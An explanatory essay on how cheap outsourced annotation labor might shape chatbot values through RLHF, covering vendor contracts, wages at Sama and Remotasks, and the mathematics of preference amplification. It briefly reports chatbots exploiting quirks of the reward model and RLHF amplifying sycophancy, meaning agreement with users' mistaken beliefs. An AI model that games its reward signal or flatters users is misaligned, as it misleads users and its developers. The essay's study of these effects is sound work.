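# Low-cost annotation labor and the values of AI models

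## How paid human judgments train a model and how the labor is bought

Data annotation attaches human judgments to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. Annotators are paid to label data or judge a model's answers. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need large amounts of annotation and usually get it through other firms. Many of these firms recruit in countries where wages are low; *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, names Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela.

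Much of the writing on low-cost annotation labor concerns its effects on the annotators, but the labor may also affect the models. A company that hires the cheapest people to judge its chatbot's answers could be inadvertently choosing some of the values the chatbot later displays. Whether that happens depends on how companies buy the judgments and use them in training.

### What annotators do

Some annotators sort material into categories. A company that wants to keep hate speech out of its products needs a filter trained on examples that people have labeled. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a filter at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The filter covered sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Building it meant first defining those categories and writing labeling instructions, the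 client's rules on how annotators must judge material. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) observes that small groups of researchers and practitioners write most labeling schemes, and large numbers of low-paid or unpaid workers apply them.

Other annotators read a user's request and write the answer that a good assistant ought to give, and the model learns to imitate it. This used to be a large part of the work, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026), stronger models now produce most such examples, except on some of the hardest problems.

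A preference label records which of two model answers an annotator preferred. Annotators may rate the pair on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow a tie, but the training data often records only the winner. Developers can also ask for a yes or no on a single answer or for free-text comments, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) points out.

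Finally, annotators grade models after training. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots, they gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes to record whether it invented facts, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. Such scores need not enter the training data, but they still matter because a developer who relies on them will keep the version the graders liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in the field, warned about using one vendor's annotators both to train a model and to grade it. In that case, a good grade shows that the model has learned to please those annotators, but not whether their judgments captured what the developer cared about.

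Not all of these judgments involve values. An annotator can check whether an answer kept to two paragraphs by counting. Privacy International reports a puzzle from an image-labeling course about whether a shirt reflected in a mirror counts as a shirt. That is ambiguous, but it isn't a moral question, and a line in the instructions can settle it. A judgment is contested when informed people would still disagree after reading the same rule, as they would about borderline cases of hate speech and harassment. Whether an answer is harmful is also contested, and the InstructGPT team stopped asking annotators that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The team instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class.

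Preference labels depend the most on the annotator's own judgment. The annotator has to weigh accuracy, tone, caution and usefulness against each other and choose one answer, often when both are acceptable. In the 2019 experiment, annotators disagreed significantly even when they understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent.

### From a pair of answers to a tuned model

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is trained on a vast body of text, mostly from the web. A base model only continues text. Lambert shows one that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A tuned model, the same kind of model after further training on instructions and preferences, answered in two sentences and stopped.

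Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to train a model on human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the fullest public account of an early commercial case, InstructGPT. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first trained the base model on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answered questions, though not always well.

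Annotators then recorded which answers they preferred. Suppose a user asks how to tell her parents that she will not marry the man they have in mind. Answer A advises her to put her own wishes first and say so plainly. Answer B suggests that she ask a trusted aunt to speak to them. An annotator prefers B, and the dataset gains one row: the question, the two answers, and the annotator's choice. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 such pairs per ranking, and repeated this for about 33,000 prompts.

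People can't rank every answer a model produces during training, so a second model, called the reward model, scores the answers instead. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. Training goes through the pairs and adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. The gap between two numbers represents the odds that an annotator would pick one answer over the other. If annotators often favored answers like B, the reward model will score family mediation highly, even in answers that no annotator saw.

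In the last step, the developer uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting version. Without it, the chatbot would learn to exploit quirks of the reward model, which only roughly approximates what annotators like.

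The number of people involved can be small. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If they had split the work evenly, each would have handled about 800 of the ranking prompts. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons, although any two contractors agreed only about 73 percent of the time.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, but the labels serve the same purpose. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers increasingly train the model on the result of that check instead. They still use preferences for style, tone and other qualities that no program can verify, and Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference labels as a competitive advantage.

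### How developers buy the labor

Large technology companies mostly buy annotation from outside firms, called vendors, instead of employing annotators themselves. Muldoon and colleagues (2024), in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, give three reasons: the work requires many people, it is expensive, and developers often lack the means to control its quality at that scale. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research center SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 vendors working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. She worked from public sources, so the true number is probably higher.

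Vendors come in two main types. Outsourcing firms, such as Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has offices in Nairobi, typically have employees, offices and shifts. Crowdwork platforms, such as Outlier, which belongs to the American company Scale AI, have a website where a large, changing crowd of independent contractors picks up tasks. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that companies and call centers recruit some of the country's annotators, but most join international platforms on their own and count as independent "work providers". There may be other firms between the vendor and the annotator. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. An annotator at the end of such a chain may not know which company will use the labels, or for what.

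Lambert, who has trained models at two AI organizations, describes how developers buy labels, partly from experience. The developer and vendor sign a contract, then agree on the labeling instructions, a long document full of priorities and borderline cases. A contract of around half a million dollars might run for six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, because the first weeks are for working out what the instructions mean in practice. A developer can control in detail what annotators are to decide while having little to do with what they earn. For *SAM 3* (2025), a model that picks out objects in images, the research team checked the vendor's work, met the vendor weekly, answered questions about odd cases in a shared spreadsheet and kept revising the guidelines, but it left the annotators' hourly wage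 to the vendor.

The developer's price still matters. A few large clients often account for much of a vendor's income, and Silva argues that they use this leverage to press for lower prices and tight deadlines, which the vendor passes on to workers. The developer may also supervise the work directly. A Sama employee who worked on Meta's products told Arends that everything ran on Meta's software, and that Meta's tracking system recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks.

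How annotators are paid depends roughly on the type of vendor. Outsourcing firms tend to pay by the hour or month, so a slow, careful annotator earns as much as a quick one, at least until the firm reviews their productivity. Platforms tend to pay a piece rate, which is a fixed sum per task, so spending longer on a task lowers the annotator's hourly wage. One annotator who spoke to AFP (2025) earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Former Scale AI employees have described a mechanism that adjusts pay according to how many annotators are available and how soon the client needs the work.

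Many platforms require unpaid training courses and qualifying tests before an annotator's first paid task. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers, which is a sensible way to get consistent data but also filters out people who see things differently. Annotators may also face a timer that returns unfinished tasks to the pool for someone else to claim. Silva notes that on crowdwork platforms, payment depends on the client's approval of the work. This condition rewards accuracy when the task is to count pedestrians, but when the task is to say which of two answers is better, it gives annotators a reason to consider which one the client would choose.

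### From price to values: the chain and its rivals

The suspicion that cheap labor shapes a model's values depends on three causal steps. What developers pay must affect who is in the annotator pool, the set of people whose labels go into one dataset, and the conditions they work in. The pool and its conditions must then affect the labels, and those differences in the labels must change the model. If any step fails, the way developers hire may still be unjust to annotators, but it doesn't affect the model's values.

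The link from price to the pool of annotators looks the safest, though vendors never choose on price alone. Privacy International describes an industry that moves to wherever skills, internet connections and wages suit it. Choosing on price brings cultural distance, the gap between the norms of the annotators and those of the people who will use the model, and precarity, the dependence on low-paid, irregular work that can disappear without notice. Either can occur without the other. A well-paid annotator in Manila may hold different views on marriage from a user in Ohio, while an annotator in Ohio may be rushing through tasks to pay the rent.

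The link from pool to labels requires people in two countries to label differently when they have the client's rules in front of them and, often, their pay at stake. Different answers in an opinion survey are not enough. For the last link, from labels to model, that difference must also survive the discarding of bad batches, the compression of many people's judgments into one score, the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point, and any later training. The result, if any, is an imprint: a lasting difference in a model's behavior caused by who annotated or by the conditions they worked in.

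Three other things could produce the same behavior. A tuned model may keep recommending the trusted aunt because annotators in one country found that advice wise, or because the labeling instructions told them to favor answers that avoid family conflict. In the second case, annotators anywhere would have picked B. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own model hedged too much on simple questions because they had instructed annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts. They also wrote that their annotators' preferences reflected the instructions, being paid for the work, and who was giving the orders. Lambert lists whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values as an open question in the field.

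The advice may also come from the pretraining text, which includes many advice columns and family novels. In that case, tuning only brought out what the base model already contained.

The remaining alternative is feedback written by a model instead of an annotator. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers using a principle from a written list, and its choice replaces the human preference label. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's less than a cent. How the leading developers now combine the two is not public. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documentation of six model families and found little on how developers select and train annotators or on how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias,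 while model-written labels are consistent but systematically biased. The claim about human labels assumes that annotators' biases mostly cancel out, which is less obvious when a vendor has recruited them all in one city at the same rate of pay. If the model that writes the labels was itself trained on human preference labels, it could also pass some of those annotators' influence on to the next model.

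## How a change of annotators would change a model: the formal argument

Suppose the developer in the marriage example switches to a cheaper vendor in another country. Only the annotators change; the questions, answers and labeling instructions stay the same. If one knows how the old and new annotators differ, one can use the mathematics of RLHF to predict how much the chatbot's advice would change.

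### From votes to rewards

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the gap between two answers' rewards into the chance that an annotator prefers one of them:

chance that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of B − reward of A

This is the logistic function of the gap. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the rewards to make those choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the odds.

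The formula has no term for who made the choice. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each annotator has private rewards, and if pairs are assigned to annotators at random, the dataset shows the average of their individual probabilities. With two groups of annotators, this average is weighted by each group's share of the labels.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Annotators in group 1 pick B, the answer about the trusted aunt, 45 percent of the time, and annotators in group 2 pick it 65 percent of the time. The old vendor's pool is 80 percent group 1, so B wins 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 65 = 49 percent of its labels. The new vendor's pool is only 30 percent group 1, and B wins 59 percent. The reward gap moves from about −0.04 to about +0.36. The majority has flipped although no individual changed her mind. (Whether annotators in two countries really differ by 20 points on such a question is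 an empirical matter.)

The developer can't see this in the labels, because a uniform pool in which every annotator picks B 59 percent of the time would produce the same data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that a developer can't identify the types of annotator from pairwise choices alone, and would need rankings of at least three answers to do so.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when there are many possible answers, Bradley-Terry training on a mixed pool of annotators ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The annotators are in effect the voters, so whoever recruits them decides whose preferences are counted.

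### What optimization does to a small gap

In the ideal case, the last step of RLHF has a simple result. The tuned model's odds of writing B instead of A equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap / penalty strength). A weaker penalty on drift magnifies the same gap. If the starting model picks each answer half the time, the invented numbers give:

| Pool | Labels favoring B | Reward gap | Model writes B, penalty 1 | Model writes B, penalty 0.1 |
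|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old vendor (80% group 1) | 49% | −0.04 | 49% | 40% |
| New vendor (30% group 1) | 59% | +0.36 | 59% | 97% |

With the weaker penalty, a 10-point difference in the labels becomes a 57-point difference in the chatbot's answers. A user could get either kind of advice from the old model, but the new one would almost always mention the aunt, even though four in ten labels favored the other advice.

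*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this amplification preference collapse. Without a penalty for moving away from its starting version, a model trained on a 51 to 49 split gives the majority's answer every time. The usual penalty doesn't restore the true proportions, because it pulls the model towards whatever its starting version favored. Both problems remain even if the reward model is perfect. Xiao and colleagues propose a different term that rewards variety and in theory makes the model's answers match the annotators' proportions. In their test on Llama-2-7B, a small open model, it reduced the mismatch by about 29 percent. So the amplification comes from the usual optimization method, and developers could choose another.

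*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when tuning amplifies sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but its main theorem covers any trait that an answer may have. Tuning makes a trait more common if, among the answers the starting model might write, those with the trait tend to earn higher rewards than those without it. This comparison gives extra weight to the very highest rewards. The labels that matter are those that compare an answer with the trait to an answer without it.

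This leaves two ways for an annotator bias to have little effect. First, the starting model may almost never produce the favored answer. If it wrote B once in a thousand times, the new vendor's pool would raise that to less than 4 percent, even at a penalty of 0.1. Second, rare, heavy losses may outweigh many narrow wins. In another invented example, nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections. This second protection is fragile because the average reward decides the outcome only when optimization is very light. With these numbers, a penalty of 1 would already raise agreement from 50 to about 57 percent, since the model stops writing the very bad answers and keeps the rest.

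Shapira and colleagues also tested part of the theory. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favored it and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the reward affects behavior, but little evidence about why agreeing replies scored higher on some questions, because the study did not vary the annotators. Annotators may like supportive answers in general, or they may share the user's misconception, in which case it would matter whom the vendor hired.

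### Why more labels do not remove a shared tilt

Collecting tens of thousands of labels cancels out annotators' independent errors, but it would not remove the overall preference for B among the new vendor's annotators. Those who misread a question or click at random are as likely to favor A as B, so their mistakes only pull the result towards 50 percent. If coin flips replaced a fifth of the new vendor's labels, B's share would fall from 59 to about 57 percent, and at a penalty of 0.1 the tuned model would still write B about 95 percent of the time.

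Collecting more labels does not remove a tilt that the annotators share, because the additional labels have the same tilt. Ten times as many labels from the new vendor would establish more precisely that its pool favors B by 59 to 41, but would not move the 59 towards the old vendor's 49. When only one annotator sees each pair, as in most of the InstructGPT data, the reward model averages over similar questions instead of repeated votes. A shared tilt still survives if it recurs across a whole class of questions, such as those about family conflict.

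Correlation between annotators is a separate problem. People who share an office, a trainer and a schedule tend to make similar choices, so each new label gives the developer less information than a label from a stranger would. Survey statisticians measure this loss with a formula from Leslie Kish. If any two labels in a pool have correlation r, then n labels carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to no more than 100.

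With 10,000 independent labels, the margin of error on B's share is about one percentage point either way. The correlation between labels raises that margin to about ten points. It doesn't bias the average, but it does make a single pool of annotators a poor guide to what annotators elsewhere would have chosen. A developer who sees 49 percent from one vendor and 59 percent from another may be unable to tell whether the gap would persist or is specific to one batch.

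Checking whether annotators agree doesn't solve this problem, because annotators who share a bias will agree. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and language models, recognizes that judges may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. Its examples of shared bias come from language models acting as judges, but the reasoning applies equally to forty people trained in the same room.

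Real inconsistency, unlike a fair coin, may favor one side. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 100 annotators who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Erratic labeling therefore made the pool look more permissive. This may partly be because a careless rating of an obviously dangerous request can only be too low. The paper also found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is a reason not to assume that a pool from a poorer country would be more erratic.

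### Annotators under strain

The two groups in the two-group example could be the same annotators on good days and bad days. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the averaging argument to an annotator's state, meaning her mood, attention and self-control while she works. A state shift is a systematic, sustained change in that state caused by working conditions and outside pressures. It becomes a confound when the recorded preference reflects the state instead of a stable judgment of the answers. If annotators under the same conditions shift together, the bias is also correlated across them.

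The same arithmetic applies to annotators under strain. If they produce 20 percent of the labels, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer, the pool's average rises by 3 points. Starting from an even split, that creates a reward gap of 0.12. At a penalty of 0.1, the chatbot would go from giving such answers half the time to about 77 percent of the time. Correlation among annotators wouldn't change the 3 points, but it would make them harder to detect. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

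Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained distress makes people favor answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and put off practical advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity". Annotators could be distressed by other work, if a vendor moves them between violent material and preference tasks, or by preference tasks about abuse or suicide.

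They derive five predictions:

- Annotators' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen.
- Models show the style mainly on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different annotators under different conditions diverge most on those emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical redirection when a user is distressed.
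- On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models engage supportively more often and give fewer stock refusals.

The proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each. Software would measure features such as the density of validating phrases, the number of hedges and how early the first validating sentence appears. A planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. GPT-4o, another model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training, so the pilot could show whether the measurements work but not whether strained human annotators affect a chatbot.

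This argument is a hypothesis without data. The paper acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and that little of it concerns preference ranking. Only the prediction about exposure can be tested directly on annotators, and that requires records that companies don't publish. The effects predicted in models could also have another explanation. The paper contrasts its emotional style with a general warmth that is equal across all topics, but instructions telling annotators to reward responses that comfort distressed users would also produce warmth specifically in conversations with those users. Experiments that impose deadlines on annotators involve a different kind of pressure, but they come closer to a causal test than any audit of finished models could.

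### What can swamp the effect

The formulas describe one stage of training with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Labeling instructions can remove the difference between the two groups' labels before training starts. If both groups follow a rule in favor of family mediation 90 percent of the time, B gets 90 percent of the labels from either vendor. Screening annotators for agreement with the client's researchers could also bring the new pool's preferences back in line with the old pool's.

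A reward model also has biases that don't come from annotators, because developers build it from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based reward model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while a Gemma-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, preferred "Love". That difference can't come from the annotators, who were the same for both models. A comparison of two vendors' annotator pools would therefore have to use the same base model to show whether the annotators made a difference.

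The most serious difficulty is that ordinary preference labels may contain few choices between values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers set most of those positions, often early on. Later training on two popular preference datasets generally changed them little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in style. Some positions moved more, such as on climate change, where one run of RLHF raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 20 points.

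Bhatia and colleagues then built artificial pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. RLHF still hardly moved the model at the usual penalty, though a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. A method that trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, moved it much further. The marriage example has two clearly opposed answers and a weak penalty, so it is close to the most favorable case for an imprint. If example answers do more than preference labels to set a model's values, annotators may have had more influence when they wrote examples than when they chose between two answers. Language models have since taken over most of the work of writing examples.

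## Where annotators are hired and at what price

The formal argument assumes that a developer moves its annotation to a cheaper country. Contracts would show how often that happens and how much it saves, but developers and vendors rarely publish them. The evidence comes from a few leaked documents, the appendices of research papers, job advertisements, and reporting on companies that entered or left a country.

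### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

The best-documented case is OpenAI's work with Sama in Nairobi. Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four employees.

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The labels were for a filter that OpenAI confirmed it eventually built into ChatGPT. From November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen annotators worked in three teams, one for each subject.

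Junior annotators, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 a month because of the explicit material and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. The senior annotators who checked their work could earn up to $2 an hour. The legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. Sama disputed these figures and said pay ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the most.

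OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the annotators took home. Sama said the rate covered infrastructure, salaries, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

Sama and its employees also disagree about the workload. Three employees said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. An annotator would have just over two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70, which affects how carefully anyone could have read them. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and counseling to Sama.

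Sama's contracts with OpenAI ended eight months early, apparently for reasons other than price. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said it canceled all its work for OpenAI because OpenAI had added illegal categories after the pilot began. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. But managers told four employees that a TIME article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook had prompted the decision. Sama moved most of the annotators to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

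These annotators sorted text into categories for a filter. Nothing in Perrigo's account connects them with the preference labels that trained ChatGPT's reward model, so the case is weak evidence about where the chatbot got its opinions. Their judgment could still have shaped what the filter blocked. One annotator asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence when the victim's consent became ambiguous partway through, and the document that records her question contains no reply.

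### Who compared the answers

The appendix to the InstructGPT paper is the most useful source on preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired their contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent were Bangladeshi and 17 percent were American. Seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe, accounted for 5 percent each.

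The percentages are consistent with a group of 18 people: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and seven others. OpenAI had about 40 contractors, so the percentages leave out more than half of them, and Filipinos could have made up between a tenth and nearly two thirds of the full group. The percentages also give nationality rather than residence, so a Filipino contractor may have been living in California.

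OpenAI selected annotators for skill and for agreement with its own researchers, though price may already have helped determine who the candidates were. The rough cutoff was 75 percent agreement, both in flagging sensitive passages and in ranking answers. OpenAI also graded the answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts. The team wanted annotators who could recognize sensitive speech about many different groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics and cultures they felt comfortable judging. Nearly nine in ten respondents had a university degree. The respondents thought their pay was fair, but it may still have been low by San Francisco standards, since the same wage may be good in Dhaka.

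OpenAI had used Filipino annotators before. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 30 percent of the annotators who answered a survey were Filipino, although the group leaned White and American.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic gave its priority tasks to about 30 regular annotators. It found roughly half of them on Upwork and the rest among US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons in a given week, so most of those preference labels came from the United States. Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

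*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives the company's exact rates for a related project, in which 324 US-based crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. On Mechanical Turk, the company paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers could complete at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15 to $19. On Upwork, it paid $20 an hour. The crowdworkers were not representative of the country, since two thirds had a college degree, compared with one third of Americans.

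In the same year, two developers of similar chatbots recruited largely in different countries, though both used Upwork. Anthropic could have hired cheap foreign labor but mostly did not. Comparing the two companies' models would not isolate the effect of that choice, since much else differed. These early papers also don't show whom either company relies on now.

### What the client saves

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons, and each takes five minutes. That is about 8,333 hours of work. The cost depends on which hourly rate one uses:

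| Hourly rate | What it represents | Total | Per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Highest take-home pay that Perrigo found on the OpenAI project | $16,667 | $0.17 |
| $12.50 | OpenAI's payment to Sama | $104,167 | $1.04 |
| $16 | An assumed US wage | $133,333 | $1.33 |

The US figure is within the range for Anthropic's crowdworkers. Silva reports that US annotators working on Google's AI model won a slightly lower rate, $14.50 an hour, after complaints about their pay.

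Hiring in Kenya through a vendor at $12.50 an hour saves the developer $29,167, or 22 percent, compared with hiring Americans directly at $16. The Kenyan workers' wages are 88 percent lower than the Americans', but most of that difference goes to the vendor's other costs and its profit.

That comparison understates the cost of the American option, which also needs managers, quality checks and an office or platform. Sama charged $10.50 an hour on top of a $2 wage. If a US vendor added the same amount to a $16 wage, it would charge $26.50, and the developer would save 53 percent by choosing Kenya. American overheads are probably higher, which would increase the saving.

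The tasks differ too. OpenAI paid Sama to sort passages into categories, and a vendor might well charge more for people who can compare two long chatbot answers, so the 22 percent can't be used to estimate what any developer saved on preference labels. It does show that an eightfold gap in wages can shrink to a modest gap in the price the client pays. If the saving is that modest, a developer has less reason to accept worse labels for it, and may care more about factors such as how quickly a vendor can find 500 suitable people.

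### Venezuela and Remotasks

The clearest case of companies seeking out low wages is in image annotation. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) traces the practice to the car industry, which was investing heavily in self-driving vehicles and by 2017 wanted driving footage labeled with at least 99 percent accuracy. That year, Scale AI launched its crowdwork platform, Remotasks, and first looked for contractors in the Philippines and Kenya, which had low wages, excellent English and a history of outsourcing.

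Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the time. Many well-educated people there had an internet connection and no other way to earn a living, and some worked on laptops the government had once given to schoolchildren. By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two rival platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, where they made up three quarters of the workforce. The platforms hadn't planned this, but Scale's executives saw an opportunity, and in 2019 Scale began recruiting aggressively in what was then one of the cheapest labor markets in the world. It wanted Venezuelans for its most laborious projects, labeling the three-dimensional laser scans that self-driving cars use.

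In early 2020 Scale invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, a program with extra training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage, which it presented as help for people in hardship. Membership rose when the pandemic began. A few months in, Scale stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week. At the start of 2021 it cut the bonuses, and in April it closed the program and moved everyone back to the ordinary platform. Scale's official explanation was that the program had been an experiment that had ended.

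Florian Alexander Schmidt, a professor in Dresden who studies the industry, attributes Venezuela's role to poverty combined with good infrastructure. Poverty alone would not have been enough, since the work requires computers, internet connections and people who can follow detailed instructions. Schmidt expects that another country in crisis could take Venezuela's place.

Platforms also set pay by location. Appen, a large Australian vendor, told MIT Technology Review that it adjusts the rate for each task to the minimum wage where the worker lives. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project that asked people to photograph and film their own identity documents. It paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil, and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico. The client did not recruit only where pay was lowest, presumably because it needed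 American documents as well.

This is good evidence that price affects who does the work, but the task is a poor guide to how annotators influence a model's values. Someone who draws a box around a parked car has little opportunity to express a view on marriage or immigration. A company can also hire wherever labor is cheapest for such work, because annotators need hardly any of the user's language. Comparing the tone and tact of two English answers requires good English, which narrows the choice of countries considerably.

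### Why companies leave

Developers and vendors consider more than wages when they decide whether to leave a country. Several of the best-known departures were not moves to a cheaper one.

Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (2024) reproduces an email to Kenyan users announcing the end of operations there from March 8. The journalist Jon Gold reports that Scale attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols". The platform also blocked new registrations in several other countries, including Thailand. Scale first said it had given three weeks' notice, then conceded that the Kenyan users had never received it. The company's explanation is vague, but it had made Kenya one of its first two recruiting grounds because labor there was cheap, and labor there was still cheap in 2024.

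Two years later, on April 16, 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 employees in Nairobi because Meta was ending a contract. According to KDRTV's *Meta Ends Nairobi Contract, Over 1,100 Sama Employees Face Job loss* (2026), Sama had tried to keep the work and expected the contract to end that month. Sama's country head said only that changes to client programs are normal in outsourcing.

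The annotators attributed the layoffs more specifically to a February news story, in which Swedish journalists revealed that people in Nairobi were reviewing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) reports that the footage included bathroom visits, bank cards and pornography. Kenya's data protection authority confirmed an investigation on March 31. One Sama employee told Arends that the annotators' task queues were empty by midnight on the day the story came out, and that staff were told the story was the reason for the layoffs. Meta did not respond to Arends, so its motive remains unconfirmed.

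That employee had been with Sama for over a decade and earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230. A junior annotator on the OpenAI project made about the same, $240 a month in salary and bonus, more than four years earlier. It seems unlikely that Meta left because Kenyan wages had become too high, though the rate it paid Sama is not public. We also learn little about chatbots from the contract, because Sama had announced in January 2023 that it was giving up language work and content moderation to focus on computer vision.

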